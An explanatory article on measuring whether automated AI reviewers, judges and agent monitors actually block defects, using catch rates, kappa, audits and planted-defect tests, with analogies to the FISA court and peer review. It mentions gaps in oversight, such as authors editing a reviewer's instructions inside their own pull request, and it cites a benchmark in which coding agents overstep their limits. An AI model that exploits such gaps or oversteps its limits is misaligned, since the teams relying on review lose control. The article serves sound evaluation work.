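# How to tell whether an automated AI reviewer ever blocks anything

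## What automated reviewers do and how one can fail to block

An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a piece of work, or an action that another program is about to take, and gives a verdict on it. In software the piece of work is usually a pull request, meaning a proposed change to a codebase that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the main version. (Meta calls the same thing a diff.)

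Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of a reviewer that the company had already been running on its own code for months, describes one such pull request. An engineer had changed one line in a production service. The change looked routine, the kind that colleagues normally approve quickly. The reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the part of the service that checks who is logging in. The fault was fixed before the merge, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

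This is a vendor's success story, but the reviewer did not block anything. Anthropic had built it to comment and left approval to people. The fault stayed out of the service because an engineer read the comment and acted on it. If the engineer had ignored the comment, the reviewer would not have prevented the merge.

### Verdicts and the rates that describe them

Code reviewers are one kind among several. A grader, or judge, reads an answer to a question and marks it right or wrong, or gives it a score that becomes a verdict once someone sets a pass mark. A model acting as referee reads a scientific paper and recommends that a journal or conference accept or reject it. A monitor reads what an AI agent is doing or proposes to do, for instance a command that would delete files, and either lets it pass or raises an alarm. What counts as a defect varies accordingly (a bug, a wrong answer, an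 unsound experiment, a harmful action), but the bookkeeping is the same. The item is either defective or sound and the reviewer either rejects or approves it, which gives four possible outcomes. Here they are for 200 invented pull requests:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Sound | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The *defect rate*, or base rate, is the share of submitted items that are defective, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The *block rate* is the share of all submitted items that the reviewer rejects, 30 of 200, or 15%. The *approval rate* is the remaining 85%. Anyone with access to the logs can work out the block and approval rates. The defect rate and other quantities that depend on knowing which items were defective are harder to get. One way to get that knowledge is to use a *planted defect* (also called a seeded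 defect), a fault that a tester deliberately puts into an item to see whether the reviewer rejects it.

The *catch rate* is the share of defective items that the reviewer rejects, in this example 22 of 40, or 55%. The other 45% is the *miss rate*, or false acceptance rate. The *false rejection rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects, here 8 of 160, or 5%. The reviewer's *discrimination*, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, or 50 percentage points. A perfect reviewer would score 100, and a score of zero means the verdict carries no information about quality.

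Published studies use other names for these quantities, and they differ on which verdict they call "positive". A defect the reviewer misses is a false negative if rejection is positive, but a false positive if approval is. When rejection is positive, the catch rate is called recall or sensitivity. The names used here avoid this ambiguity by describing what happened to the item.

A reviewer can let defects through in quite different ways. The next table compares four reviewers, starting with the one above, on the same 200 pull requests.

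| Reviewer | Defective items rejected (of 40) | Sound items rejected (of 160) | Block rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 22 | 8 | 15% | 55% | 5% | 50 points |
| A more lenient one | 16 | 4 | 10% | 40% | 2.5% | 37.5 points |
| A rubber stamp | 1 | 4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| One that rejects at random | 6 | 24 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |

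*Leniency* is a tendency to approve that lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. A lenient reviewer can still tell good work from bad, and the one here is right in 16 of its 20 rejections, a slightly higher proportion than its stricter counterpart. A *rubber stamp* approves nearly everything, whatever its quality. The random reviewer also has zero discrimination, but it isn't lenient, since it blocks as often as the reviewer that works. The rubber stamp passes 39 of the 40 defects but delays few sound changes, whereas the random reviewer stops six defects and holds up 24 sound changes. A stricter threshold might bring out some judgement in a rubber stamp, but changing the threshold will not improve a reviewer that rejects at random.

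### From noticing to stopping

None of these rates measure what happens after the verdict, and a verdict alone does not keep a bug out of a product. The reviewer has to notice the bug and reject the item because of it, and the rejection has to stop the work. A review is a *gate* if a rejected item cannot go ahead until something changes.

Suppose the reviewer in the first table mentions the fault in 30 of the 40 defective pull requests and rejects 22 of those 30, but administrators merge four of the 22 anyway. The reviewer has noticed 75% of the defects and stopped 45%. The shares multiply (30/40 × 22/30 × 18/22 = 18/40), so if rejections never prevent a merge, the product is zero, however many defects the reviewer notices. A reviewer may also reject a defective item for an irrelevant reason, such as a badly named variable, and the defect will then count towards the catch rate even though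 the reviewer never noticed it.

**Noticing.** Some defects escape because the reviewer never reads the relevant material. Until August 2026, GitHub's built-in reviewer, Copilot code review, could not handle pull requests above 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026). A reviewer may also need to see more than the changed lines. In a worked example from Anthropic's training material, a pull request adds a claim-status panel to an insurer's customer portal. The reviewer reports that the panel fetches data every time the page redraws, although the project's written plan requires a stored copy because an older system behind the portal accepts only 50 requests a second. A reviewer that looked only at the changed lines would not have seen the plan, and the code might have seemed fine.

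Authors can also influence what the reviewer looks for. Copilot takes its custom instructions from the branch that contains the author's changes, which GitHub says lets people try out new instructions before merging them. An author can presumably also change the instructions that Copilot uses to review a pull request in that same pull request.

**Rejecting.** A reviewer can describe a fault accurately and still approve the work, as when AI referees voice concerns about a paper and then recommend acceptance. In code review, this is sometimes a deliberate setting. CodeRabbit's reviewer grades its findings by severity, and a customer can choose to have only Critical findings lead to rejection, with Major ones still shown as advice. Such a threshold is reasonable because few teams want a quibble about style to hold up a release. But any real defect that the reviewer grades too low counts as a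 miss, even though the reviewer described it in a comment.

On GitHub, a reviewer can submit a review as "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a request for changes as "purely informational" unless the repository has a rule that requires pull requests. With that rule in place, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves, though owners and administrators can still merge if that reviewer has left the organisation or is unavailable. The same verdict from the same model can therefore block a merge in one repository and not in another, depending on the repository's settings.

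### What the merge settings allow

Anthropic's managed Code Review cannot stop a merge on its own. When a pull request opens, several agents read the change and the surrounding code, each looking for a different type of fault. A further step checks their findings against how the code actually behaves to remove false alarms, and the tool posts the rest as comments on the pull request. "Important" marks a bug worth fixing before the merge, "nit" marks a minor point, and a third label marks bugs that existed before the change.

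The service also posts a check, GitHub's term for an automated result displayed beside a pull request. A repository can make a check compulsory, so that a failure prevents merging. But as Anthropic documented the service in October 2026, its check always ends as "neutral", which never blocks merging, whatever the agents find and even if the review crashes or runs out of time. The insurer's pull request had two Important findings (the other was an error path that wrote policyholders' names to a log) and one nit. Code Review would not prevent its author from merging it with all three open.

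A customer who wants findings to block merges has to set that up. The check's output includes a count of findings by severity, and the customer's own automated tests can read that count and fail whenever it includes an Important finding. Anthropic's Claude Code team does let open findings block merges, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026).

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic added Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, repair them, and approve those that a team's policy allows (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). The reviewing part is now generally available, and the approving part, Claude Approvals, is in public beta (Cornelißen, *Claude Ship*, 2026). Claude Approvals reads a policy file in the repository, works out how many people have to agree to a change, and posts a check that shows who is still missing. That check blocks a merge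 only if the customer has made it compulsory, but Claude's approving review can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval. A policy rule that lets Claude approve does not start a code review. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that Claude can therefore approve a change that nothing has reviewed. Such an approval is based on the policy's conditions, such as how many lines changed or how risky a classifier rates the change, and not on checking the code for bugs. Customers can prevent this by allowing approval only after Code Review passes.

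Copilot has moved in the same direction. In August 2025, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, it always left a "Comment" review, never an approval or a request for changes, so its reviews did not count towards a repository's required approvals. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let it give approvals that count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, this power is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and an approval lapses when the author pushes new commits. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment alone does not affect merging.

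GitHub's documentation, as of late September 2026, mentions "Request changes" only as something Copilot does not do by default. It describes a setting that allows "Approve" but none that allows "Request changes". GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an update notice of 6 November, lists no such setting either. The documented options therefore let Copilot approve but not block, although a missing setting is weaker evidence than an explicit denial.

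Under the merge rules, turning this setting on can let through changes that would otherwise have waited for a person, but it cannot hold back a change that a person has approved. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot's approval meets the requirement. If Copilot withholds approval, the pull request waits only until a colleague with the right permissions approves it. A request for changes would be different, because it blocks the merge until the reviewer who made it lifts it. If the reviewer in the first table had this authority, 170 pull requests could merge without a second person reading them, 18 of them defective, and the other 30 would go to a colleague. A team short of reviewers might accept that as a way of sorting its queue. The risk depends on the defect rate, the miss rate, and how carefully the colleague reads what is left.

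Teams can return the formal decision to people. According to Anthropic's training material, requiring a set number of approvals doesn't ensure that a person is involved, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. The material recommends requiring approval from code owners, those named as responsible for each part of the codebase, and making sure that they are people.

CodeRabbit shows that it is technically possible for a reviewer to both approve and block pull requests. With its automatic approvals switched on (they are off by default), it requests changes when it finds a blocking fault, and GitHub can then refuse the merge. But unless the customer changes a setting, authors can post a command on their own pull requests that closes CodeRabbit's open threads and can produce an approval without a completed review of the latest commit. An optional setting also lets CodeRabbit approve pull requests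 that it skipped, for example because they were too large to review.

### Comments without blocking power

A reviewer that only comments can still be useful. A comment was all that kept the broken authentication out of production. In its announcement, Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted Code Review. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% drew findings. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure depends on engineers marking the bad findings they see. The figures also don't show how many defects the reviewer missed or how many comments led to a fix.

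Review comments are also leading to fixes more quickly. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent can pick up an issue that a reviewer found and update the pull request before the pull request's author returns to it. This way, a reviewer with no authority over merging still changes what gets merged.

Such a reviewer gives no formal verdict, so a tester has to decide what counts as a rejection. One workable convention is to count any Important finding as one. The insurer's pull request then counts as rejected, even though its check came back neutral, and the tester can calculate a catch rate in the usual way. Whether authors act on the findings has to be measured separately. GitHub has begun to collect some of the data for this. According to a second GitHub notice, *Copilot code review* (2026), since 17 November teams have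 been able to see how people deal with Copilot's feedback in each repository. Since August, people closing a Copilot comment have been able to label it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". Only "Addressed" implies that the code changed, and that label is self-reported.

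## What an approval rate can and cannot show

A reviewer's log usually records how many items it rejected but not how many of those were defective. The block rate is therefore a sum of two unknown parts. Call the block rate b, the defect rate d, the catch rate c and the false rejection rate f. Defective items make up a share d of everything submitted, and the reviewer rejects a share c of them, which adds d·c to the block rate. Sound items make up the remaining 1 − d, and the reviewer rejects a share f of those. So

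b = d·c + (1 − d)·f

The approval rate is 1 − b, so it carries the same information.

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can catch very different numbers of defects. For example, reviewers A and B each check the same 1,000 items, 100 of them defective. A rejects 90 of the defective items and 18 of the 900 sound ones, so its catch rate is 90%, its false rejection rate is 2%, and its block rate is 10.8%. B has the same block rate but rejects its 108 items at random. On average, about 11 of those are defective and 97 are sound, so its catch rate and false rejection rate are both 10.8%. Both reviewers approve 89.2% of the items, but A lets 10 defects through and B lets through about 89.

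Many other reviewers would show the same figure. With d at 10% and b at 10.8%, the identity becomes c = 1.08 − 9f, and any pair of rates that satisfies it fits the log. The possibilities range from a reviewer that catches every defect and wrongly rejects 0.9% of the sound items to one that rejects 108 sound items and no defective ones.

The identity can also be written as b = f + d·(c − f), the false rejection rate plus the defect rate times the discrimination. When defects are rare, the second term is small however good the reviewer is. At a defect rate of 2%, going from no discrimination to perfect discrimination adds only two percentage points to the block rate, and a small increase in the false rejection rate could easily produce the same change.

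### Bounds from a known defect rate

The block rate (b) is more useful when the defect rate (d) is also known. Defective items can make up at most all of a reviewer's rejections, so the share of defects it catches cannot exceed b/d, however the reviewer works. Suppose 10% of items are defective and the reviewer blocks 2%. In a batch of 1,000, it rejects 20 items while 100 are defective, so it catches at most a fifth of the defects, even if all 20 rejections are right. At least 80 of the 980 approved items, or about 8%, are then defective.

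Although a low block rate can prove that a reviewer misses most defects, a high one rarely proves that it catches any. Every rejection could be of a sound item unless there are more rejections than sound items, which hardly ever happens. If rejections outnumber defects, the reviewer must have rejected some sound items, which is why neither A nor B could have a false rejection rate below 0.9%.

The bound also holds if a team underestimates d. If it can show only that at least 5% of its changes are defective, the catch rate is still at most b/0.05, because a higher defect rate would only lower the bound.

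### Zero blocks

Some reviewers have never rejected anything, so they caught none of whatever defects were in the log. But a short run of approvals could be luck, which leaves open what catch rate to expect from them in future.

If the reviewer's long-run block rate is b and its verdicts are independent, the chance of n approvals in a row is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for b gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when none of the n people in a trial had a particular side effect, taking 3/n as the 95% upper limit on its frequency. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for samples above 30.

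With zero blocks in 300 reviews, the block rate is thus below about 1% at the 95% confidence level. If 5% of the items are defective, the catch rate is at most about 1%/5%, or 20%. A reviewer that caught 20% of defects and never rejected sound work would complete 300 such reviews without a block about one time in 20. A higher catch rate, or any false rejections, would make such a run rarer.

The result depends heavily on the defect rate. If only 1% of items are defective, even a perfect reviewer has about a 1 in 20 chance of approving 300 in a row, so such a log rules out almost no catch rate. To exclude a catch rate above 50%, a team needs about 120 reviews without a block at a 5% defect rate and about 600 at 1%.

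All this assumes that the verdicts are independent, so that once you know the underlying rates, knowing one verdict doesn't help you predict the next. In real logs, they often aren't independent. An agent may submit ten near-identical versions of the same change, or copy one mistake into 40 files and open a pull request for each. If 300 reviews amount to 30 different tasks seen ten times each, the effective sample is closer to 30, the ceiling on the block rate rises to 10%, and at a 5% defect rate you can't rule out any catch rate. The rule also fails if someone chose the month because it had no rejections.

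The first check is whether a rejection would have appeared in the log at all. Anthropic's Code Review, for instance, always gives its check a neutral result, so a log that counts failed checks will contain no blocks from it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives similar advice to anyone reading a report of zero side effects, which is to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

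### Why accuracy flatters a rubber stamp

A team with some labelled items can report accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right. If people supplied the labels, this is the same as raw agreement with them. A reviewer that approves everything is right about every sound item, so its accuracy is 1 − d, which is high when defects are rare. The next table compares three invented reviewers when 20 items in 1,000 are defective.

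| Reviewer | Defective items rejected (of 20) | Sound items rejected (of 980) | Accuracy | Discrimination | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 8 | 10 | 97.8% | 39 points | 69.5% | 0.41 |
| Strict | 18 | 49 | 94.9% | 85 points | 92.5% | 0.40 |

Ranking the three by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by discrimination. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong report in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* that judges which approved over 96% of valid outputs caught under 25% of invalid ones. High accuracy hides this weakness when few outputs are invalid.

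Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound items approved. It equals (1 + c − f)/2, so it ranks reviewers in the same order as discrimination, and a rubber stamp scores about 50% at any defect rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges. They point out that accuracy, precision and the F1 score all shift with the mix of good and bad items, and that the choice of judge can also depend on which verdict is labelled positive.

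Discrimination alone does not determine which reviewer a team should prefer, though. Compared with the lenient reviewer, the strict one stops ten more defects but also holds up 39 more sound items, and only 18 of its 67 rejections are correct. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed defect does.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for misleading agreement figures. It is (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if the reviewer and the human labeller each kept their overall approval rate but gave their verdicts independently. For the reviewer that approves everything, Po and Pe are both 98%, so kappa is zero. The gap between raw agreement and kappa, which is called "kappa deflation" in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), is 98 points. *Reliability without Validity* also warns against taking repeatability as a sign of quality;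 a reviewer that approves everything gives the same verdict every time.

Kappa exposes a rubber stamp, but it is a poor measure of how good the other reviewers are. If the human labels are taken as the truth, Po − Pe equals 2d(1 − d)(c − f), so kappa has the same sign as discrimination, but its size also depends on the defect rate. The strict reviewer would have a kappa of 0.85 if half the items were defective, but at a 2% defect rate its kappa is 0.40, slightly below the lenient reviewer's. By the conventional labels that *AdversaBench* (2026) gives (above 0.8 is strong, 0.6 to 0.8 moderate), the strict reviewer drops from strong to below moderate with no change in its behaviour.

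*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the agents' behaviour. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on violations that involved reading files. On two rare kinds of violation, it was −0.01 for damage to the agent's environment and −0.02 for exhaustion of resources. The paper attributes the low scores largely to rarity and notes that raw agreement was high. Rarity does make kappa unreliable, because a few disputed cases determine it. But a kappa at or below zero also means that, in this sample, the judge flagged the violations no more often than it flagged everything else. A judge that never flagged anything would also have high raw agreement, because the violations were rare. The sample had too few of them to show whether the judge can spot them.

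### Correcting a count for the reviewer's errors

If someone has already measured a reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate, its block rate can be used to estimate the defect rate. Solving the identity for d gives

d = (b − f)/(c − f)

For reviewer A this is (10.8 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 10%, which is the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive on an imperfect screening test.

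*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) applies it to model evaluation, where researchers commonly report the share of answers that a judge marks correct as the model's accuracy. The paper treats approval as the positive verdict, so its "sensitivity" is 1 − f and its "specificity" is c. In its main example, the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. At these error rates, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The raw score is too high for any model with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for any above it.

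The corrected figure has its own uncertainty, because c and f are themselves estimates from a calibration set, a batch of items that people have labelled and the judge has also marked. For large samples, the variance of the estimated defect rate is approximately

[b(1 − b)/n + d²·c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − d)²·f(1 − f)/m₂] / (c − f)²

where n is the number of items the judge marked, m₁ the number of defective items in the calibration set and m₂ the number of sound ones. Marking more items shrinks only the first term. With the judge just described, half the answers wrong, and 100 calibration items of each kind, the 95% interval is about 9 points either side of the estimate even if the judge marks a million answers.

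Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value. Their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models answered better. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, averaging 18 to 27 points depending on the model.

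People could instead have put the same labelling effort into a random sample of the answers, without using a judge. On Chatbot Arena, that would have worked better than using any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close to breaking even. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to be worth using. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad items breaks even at a discrimination of about 71 points when half the items are defective, and about 86 points when a tenth are.

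The correction also works only if c and f are the same for the calibration set and the items under review. The defect rate can differ, which is useful because calibration sets often contain far more defects than normal work. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same judge can perform very differently depending on whose answers it marks. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large had a discrimination of 38 points when marking answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 9 points when marking answers by Gemma 3 12B. The 95% interval for the second figure ran from −6 to 25, so the verdicts on Gemma's answers may have carried no information. In one comparison of the two models, using the same calibration figures for both produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. A team could make the same mistake by calibrating a reviewer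 on one agent's code and applying those figures to another agent's code.

When c equals f, the correction fails because the block rate equals f whatever the defect rate, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its proof. In practice the failure is harder to notice, because the estimates of c and f are rarely exactly equal and the formula still returns a number. Suppose c is 12% and f is 10%. A block rate of 10.5% gives a defect rate of 25%, a block rate of 11% gives 50%, and a block rate of 12.5% gives 125%. A team would be reading noise, magnified fiftyfold because the formula divides by a discrimination of two points.

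The correction relies on already knowing how good the reviewer is to estimate the quality of the work, so it cannot be used to assess the reviewer.

### Innocent reasons for a low block rate

A low block rate may simply mean that few of the changes under review are defective. If 1% are defective, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. Defects may be rare because developers make few mistakes or because an earlier check catches most defects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective and automated tests stop 80 of those before review. The reviewer then receives 920 changes, of which 20 (2.2%) are defective. The tests missed those 20, so the reviewer may well catch a smaller share of them than it would have caught of the original 100.

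Deterrence may also explain a high approval rate, since authors who expect a rejection may fix weak work beforehand or never submit it. But authors must know the reviewer's habits for this to happen, so it is less plausible when the author is an agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier verdicts, unless someone has trained the agent against the reviewer or put the reviewer's standards into its instructions.

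An approval rate can hide blocks when developers fix rejected pull requests and resubmit them. If a reviewer rejects 40 of 100 pull requests, then approves all 40 after they are fixed, the approval rate is 60% by first submission, 71% by verdict (100 of 140) and 100% by pull request. The last figure would also be 100% if the developers had resubmitted the same code and the reviewer had approved it. This can happen when a reviewer's verdicts vary from run to run. A reviewer with a 55% chance of catching a defect on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of missing it at least once in three attempts. To find out whether the code was fixed, someone has to compare the rejected version with the approved one.

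### The surveillance court's approval rate

Lawyers have argued for years over which of these explanations applies to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court decides whether the government may secretly monitor suspected spies and terrorists, and in most cases its judges hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 the judges denied eleven of 33,900 requests, an approval rate of 99.97%, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* Many people thought it was. Laura Donohue, a law professor, told a Senate committee that the figure raised a "serious question" about whether the court was doing what Congress had set it up to do.

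Clarke thinks the approval rate is almost worthless as evidence. A request takes time to prepare, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, those lawyers know what the judges accept, so they have little reason to file one that will fail. The approval rate is similarly high for ordinary criminal wiretaps, which judges also review after hearing only one side. From 1968 to 2012, judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests. Clarke admits that a critic could call those reviews rubber stamps too.

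The court's defence is that the statistics leave out most of its objections. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, described the procedure in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. The government normally sends a draft application at least seven days ahead. A staff lawyer looks for weaknesses, a judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff pass that view on to the government, which can revise the application, ask for a hearing, or drop it. The published approval rate covered only final applications. In the three months from July 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes after the court had asked questions or taken action. Walton conceded that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it.

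Official reports now give both counts. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) reports 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them, eight with modifications. A separate count by the federal courts' administrative office starts from the drafts and also includes applications for physical searches alone. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court's block rate for 2025 is therefore zero if only denials of final applications count, 1% if outright denials of drafts count, and 39% if modifications and partial denials count as well. In March 2026, James Boasberg, another former presiding judge, rejected the rubber-stamp label and gave a lower estimate, putting the share of modified applications at about 20% (MLex (2026)).

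The critics' main complaint is about what the judges get to hear, which these figures do not measure. In testimony urging Congress to reform the surveillance law, Goitein (2026) objected that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. In those cases, a judge can question what an application says but is unlikely to discover that a statement in it is false.

FBI rules require agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in a surveillance application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) checked 25 approved applications against those files and found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in every one. The FBI could not find the original file for another four. The department then reviewed all 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court,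 in 27 of the applications. It considered four of the errors material, in three applications, and concluded that none undermined the court's finding of probable cause. The defect rate is 93% if any error counts, 10% if only material errors count, and zero if only errors that undermine probable cause count. The last two figures depend on the judgement of the department, which had filed the applications. The inspector general did not judge materiality.

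Clarke's argument shows that a high approval rate doesn't prove the court is failing, but it doesn't show that the court is strict. A court that accepted almost anything would also approve nearly every application. The modifications are better evidence, because they show that the court didn't simply approve every application as submitted. They don't show whether the judges changed the applications that most needed it, and the audit suggests that the judges could not have caught many of the factual errors.

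### Auditing what the reviewer approved

The audit worked because auditors checked approved items against better evidence than the reviewer had. A team can do the same for an automated reviewer, and can estimate the defect rate if it uses a random sample. The inspector general's sample was not random. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, explained that auditors had chosen the 29 applications by judgement from more than 700, so the sample's error rate cannot be assumed to apply to the rest.

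Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 pull requests and rejects 30. The team draws 200 of the 970 approvals at random, adds all 30 rejections, shuffles them and gives them to experienced engineers without the original verdicts. The engineers find defects in 12 of the 200 approvals, or 6%, and in 21 of the 30 rejections. That implies about 58 defective items among all the approvals and 79 in total, for a defect rate of 7.9%. The reviewer caught 21 of the 79, a catch rate of 27%, and wrongly rejected nine of about 921 sound items, or 1%. The estimate is rough because the sample of approvals contains only 12 defective items. The 95% interval for the defect rate among approvals is about 3.5% to 10.2%, which puts the catch rate between 18% and 38%. Even at the top of that range, the reviewer misses most defective items, which the 97% approval rate could not have shown.

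If the engineers had found nothing wrong in the 200 approvals, the rule of three would cap the share of defective approvals at 1.5%, or about 15 of the 970. With 21 correct rejections, the catch rate would be at least 59%. But if the reviewer had never rejected anything, a clean audit would show only that the submissions were good, not how the reviewer would handle a bad one.

The audit should hide the reviewer's verdicts and mix in rejected items, because engineers who know that an item has already passed may check it less carefully. The team should write down what counts as a defect before anyone looks, or the defect rate could be 93% or zero depending on the definition. Authors should not know in advance which items will be checked. When the FBI and the Justice Department ran their own accuracy reviews, field offices received notice and time to gather documents. Horowitz observed that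 this should reduce the number of problems found, yet the reviews still found about 390 issues in 39 of 42 applications.

The auditors will also miss some defects. If they catch 70% of them and raise no false alarms, the 6% defect rate they found among the approvals implies a true rate of about 8.6%. Using the same model as both reviewer and auditor makes this worse, because it may miss the same defects both times and make the approvals look cleaner than they are.

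Fiedler's simulations suggest that an estimator called PPI++ can improve the defect-rate estimate from a small random audit. PPI++ starts with the defect rate in the human-checked sample and adjusts it according to how the reviewer's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on everything else. It gives the verdicts less weight when they are uninformative, so it performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the reviewer was poor at telling defective work from sound work.

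Teams that cannot run an audit can trace later reverts, production incidents and bug reports back to approved pull requests. Many defects never surface, so this count is too low, but it gives a lower bound on d and therefore an upper bound on the catch rate.

Requiring a reviewer to reject a certain share of items, as a manager worried about rubber-stamping might do, does not make its verdicts informative. Reviewer B would meet a quota of 10.8% by picking items at random. A quota also does harm when the work is good. If 1% of submissions are defective and the reviewer must reject 5%, even a perfect reviewer has to reject at least 40 sound items in every 1,000.

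## How to test a reviewer with planted defects

A tester who plants defects already knows where they are, whereas an audit depends on people finding the defects that the reviewer approved. Planting also takes far fewer reviews. A reviewer that catches half of all defects has about a 3% chance of missing all five planted defects in a test. Ruling out that catch rate from a log of ordinary reviews takes about 120 reviews without a block when 5% of the items are defective.

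### Counting bugs by adding more

Programmers first planted errors to estimate how many bugs a program still contained. Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, written for the US Air Force in 1977, credits the idea to internal memoranda by Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM. It adapts capture-recapture, a way of counting wild animals. Biologists catch some of the fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of a later catch has tags, the tagged fish probably make up about a fifth of the lake's population. In Mills's version, the tagged fish are errors that someone adds to a program before handing it to a debugger, who doesn't know which errors are artificial. If planted and original errors are equally easy to find,

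total errors ≈ (errors found × errors planted) / planted errors found

In the Air Force document's example, a program has 80 errors of its own and 20 planted ones. The debugger finds 25 errors, six of them planted. The formula gives 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83 errors in total. Subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves 63, which is 17 too few. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been right, and if four had been, it would have been 25 too high.

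Mills wanted the number of errors left in the program, while someone testing a reviewer wants the catch rate. The debugger caught 6 of the 20 planted errors (30%) but only 19 of the 80 original ones (24%), which is why the estimate came out too low. Similarly, if a team corrects its block rate with a catch rate from planted defects, and those defects were easier to catch than the natural ones, the corrected figure will make the work look cleaner than it is.

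A variant of the method needs no planting. Two debuggers work separately, and the errors the first one finds serve as the tagged fish. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25 and six are on both lists, the estimate is again 83, although together they have found only 39. Two AI reviewers could replace the debuggers. But if both notice the obvious bugs and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two copies of one model seem especially prone to this.

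Mutation testing, another technique from the 1970s, automates the planting of defects. A tool makes many copies of a program, called "mutants", each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the project's tests on every copy. The share of mutants that fail a test is the tests' catch rate. A tester can show the same mutants to an AI reviewer. Some mutants aren't defective, though. A loop that counts up from zero by ones stops at the same point whether its condition is "less than ten" or "not equal to ten", so a reviewer is right to approve that change.

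### Airport screeners and journal referees

Planting has also been used to test people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes threat image projection, which airports in many countries use. The system adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below the required standard has to take more training. Screeners see the fake threat during their ordinary work, and it can't get onto a plane because it exists only in the image.

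Medical journals have tested their referees similarly. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names made no difference to how many weaknesses referees noticed, but it roughly halved the odds that they would recommend rejection (the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.3 to 1.0, so the effect may be small). If the effect is real, referees' recommendations depended on something besides the weaknesses they noticed.

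*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 referees at the *BMJ*. Each referee received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Referees found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Training between papers had only a slight effect.

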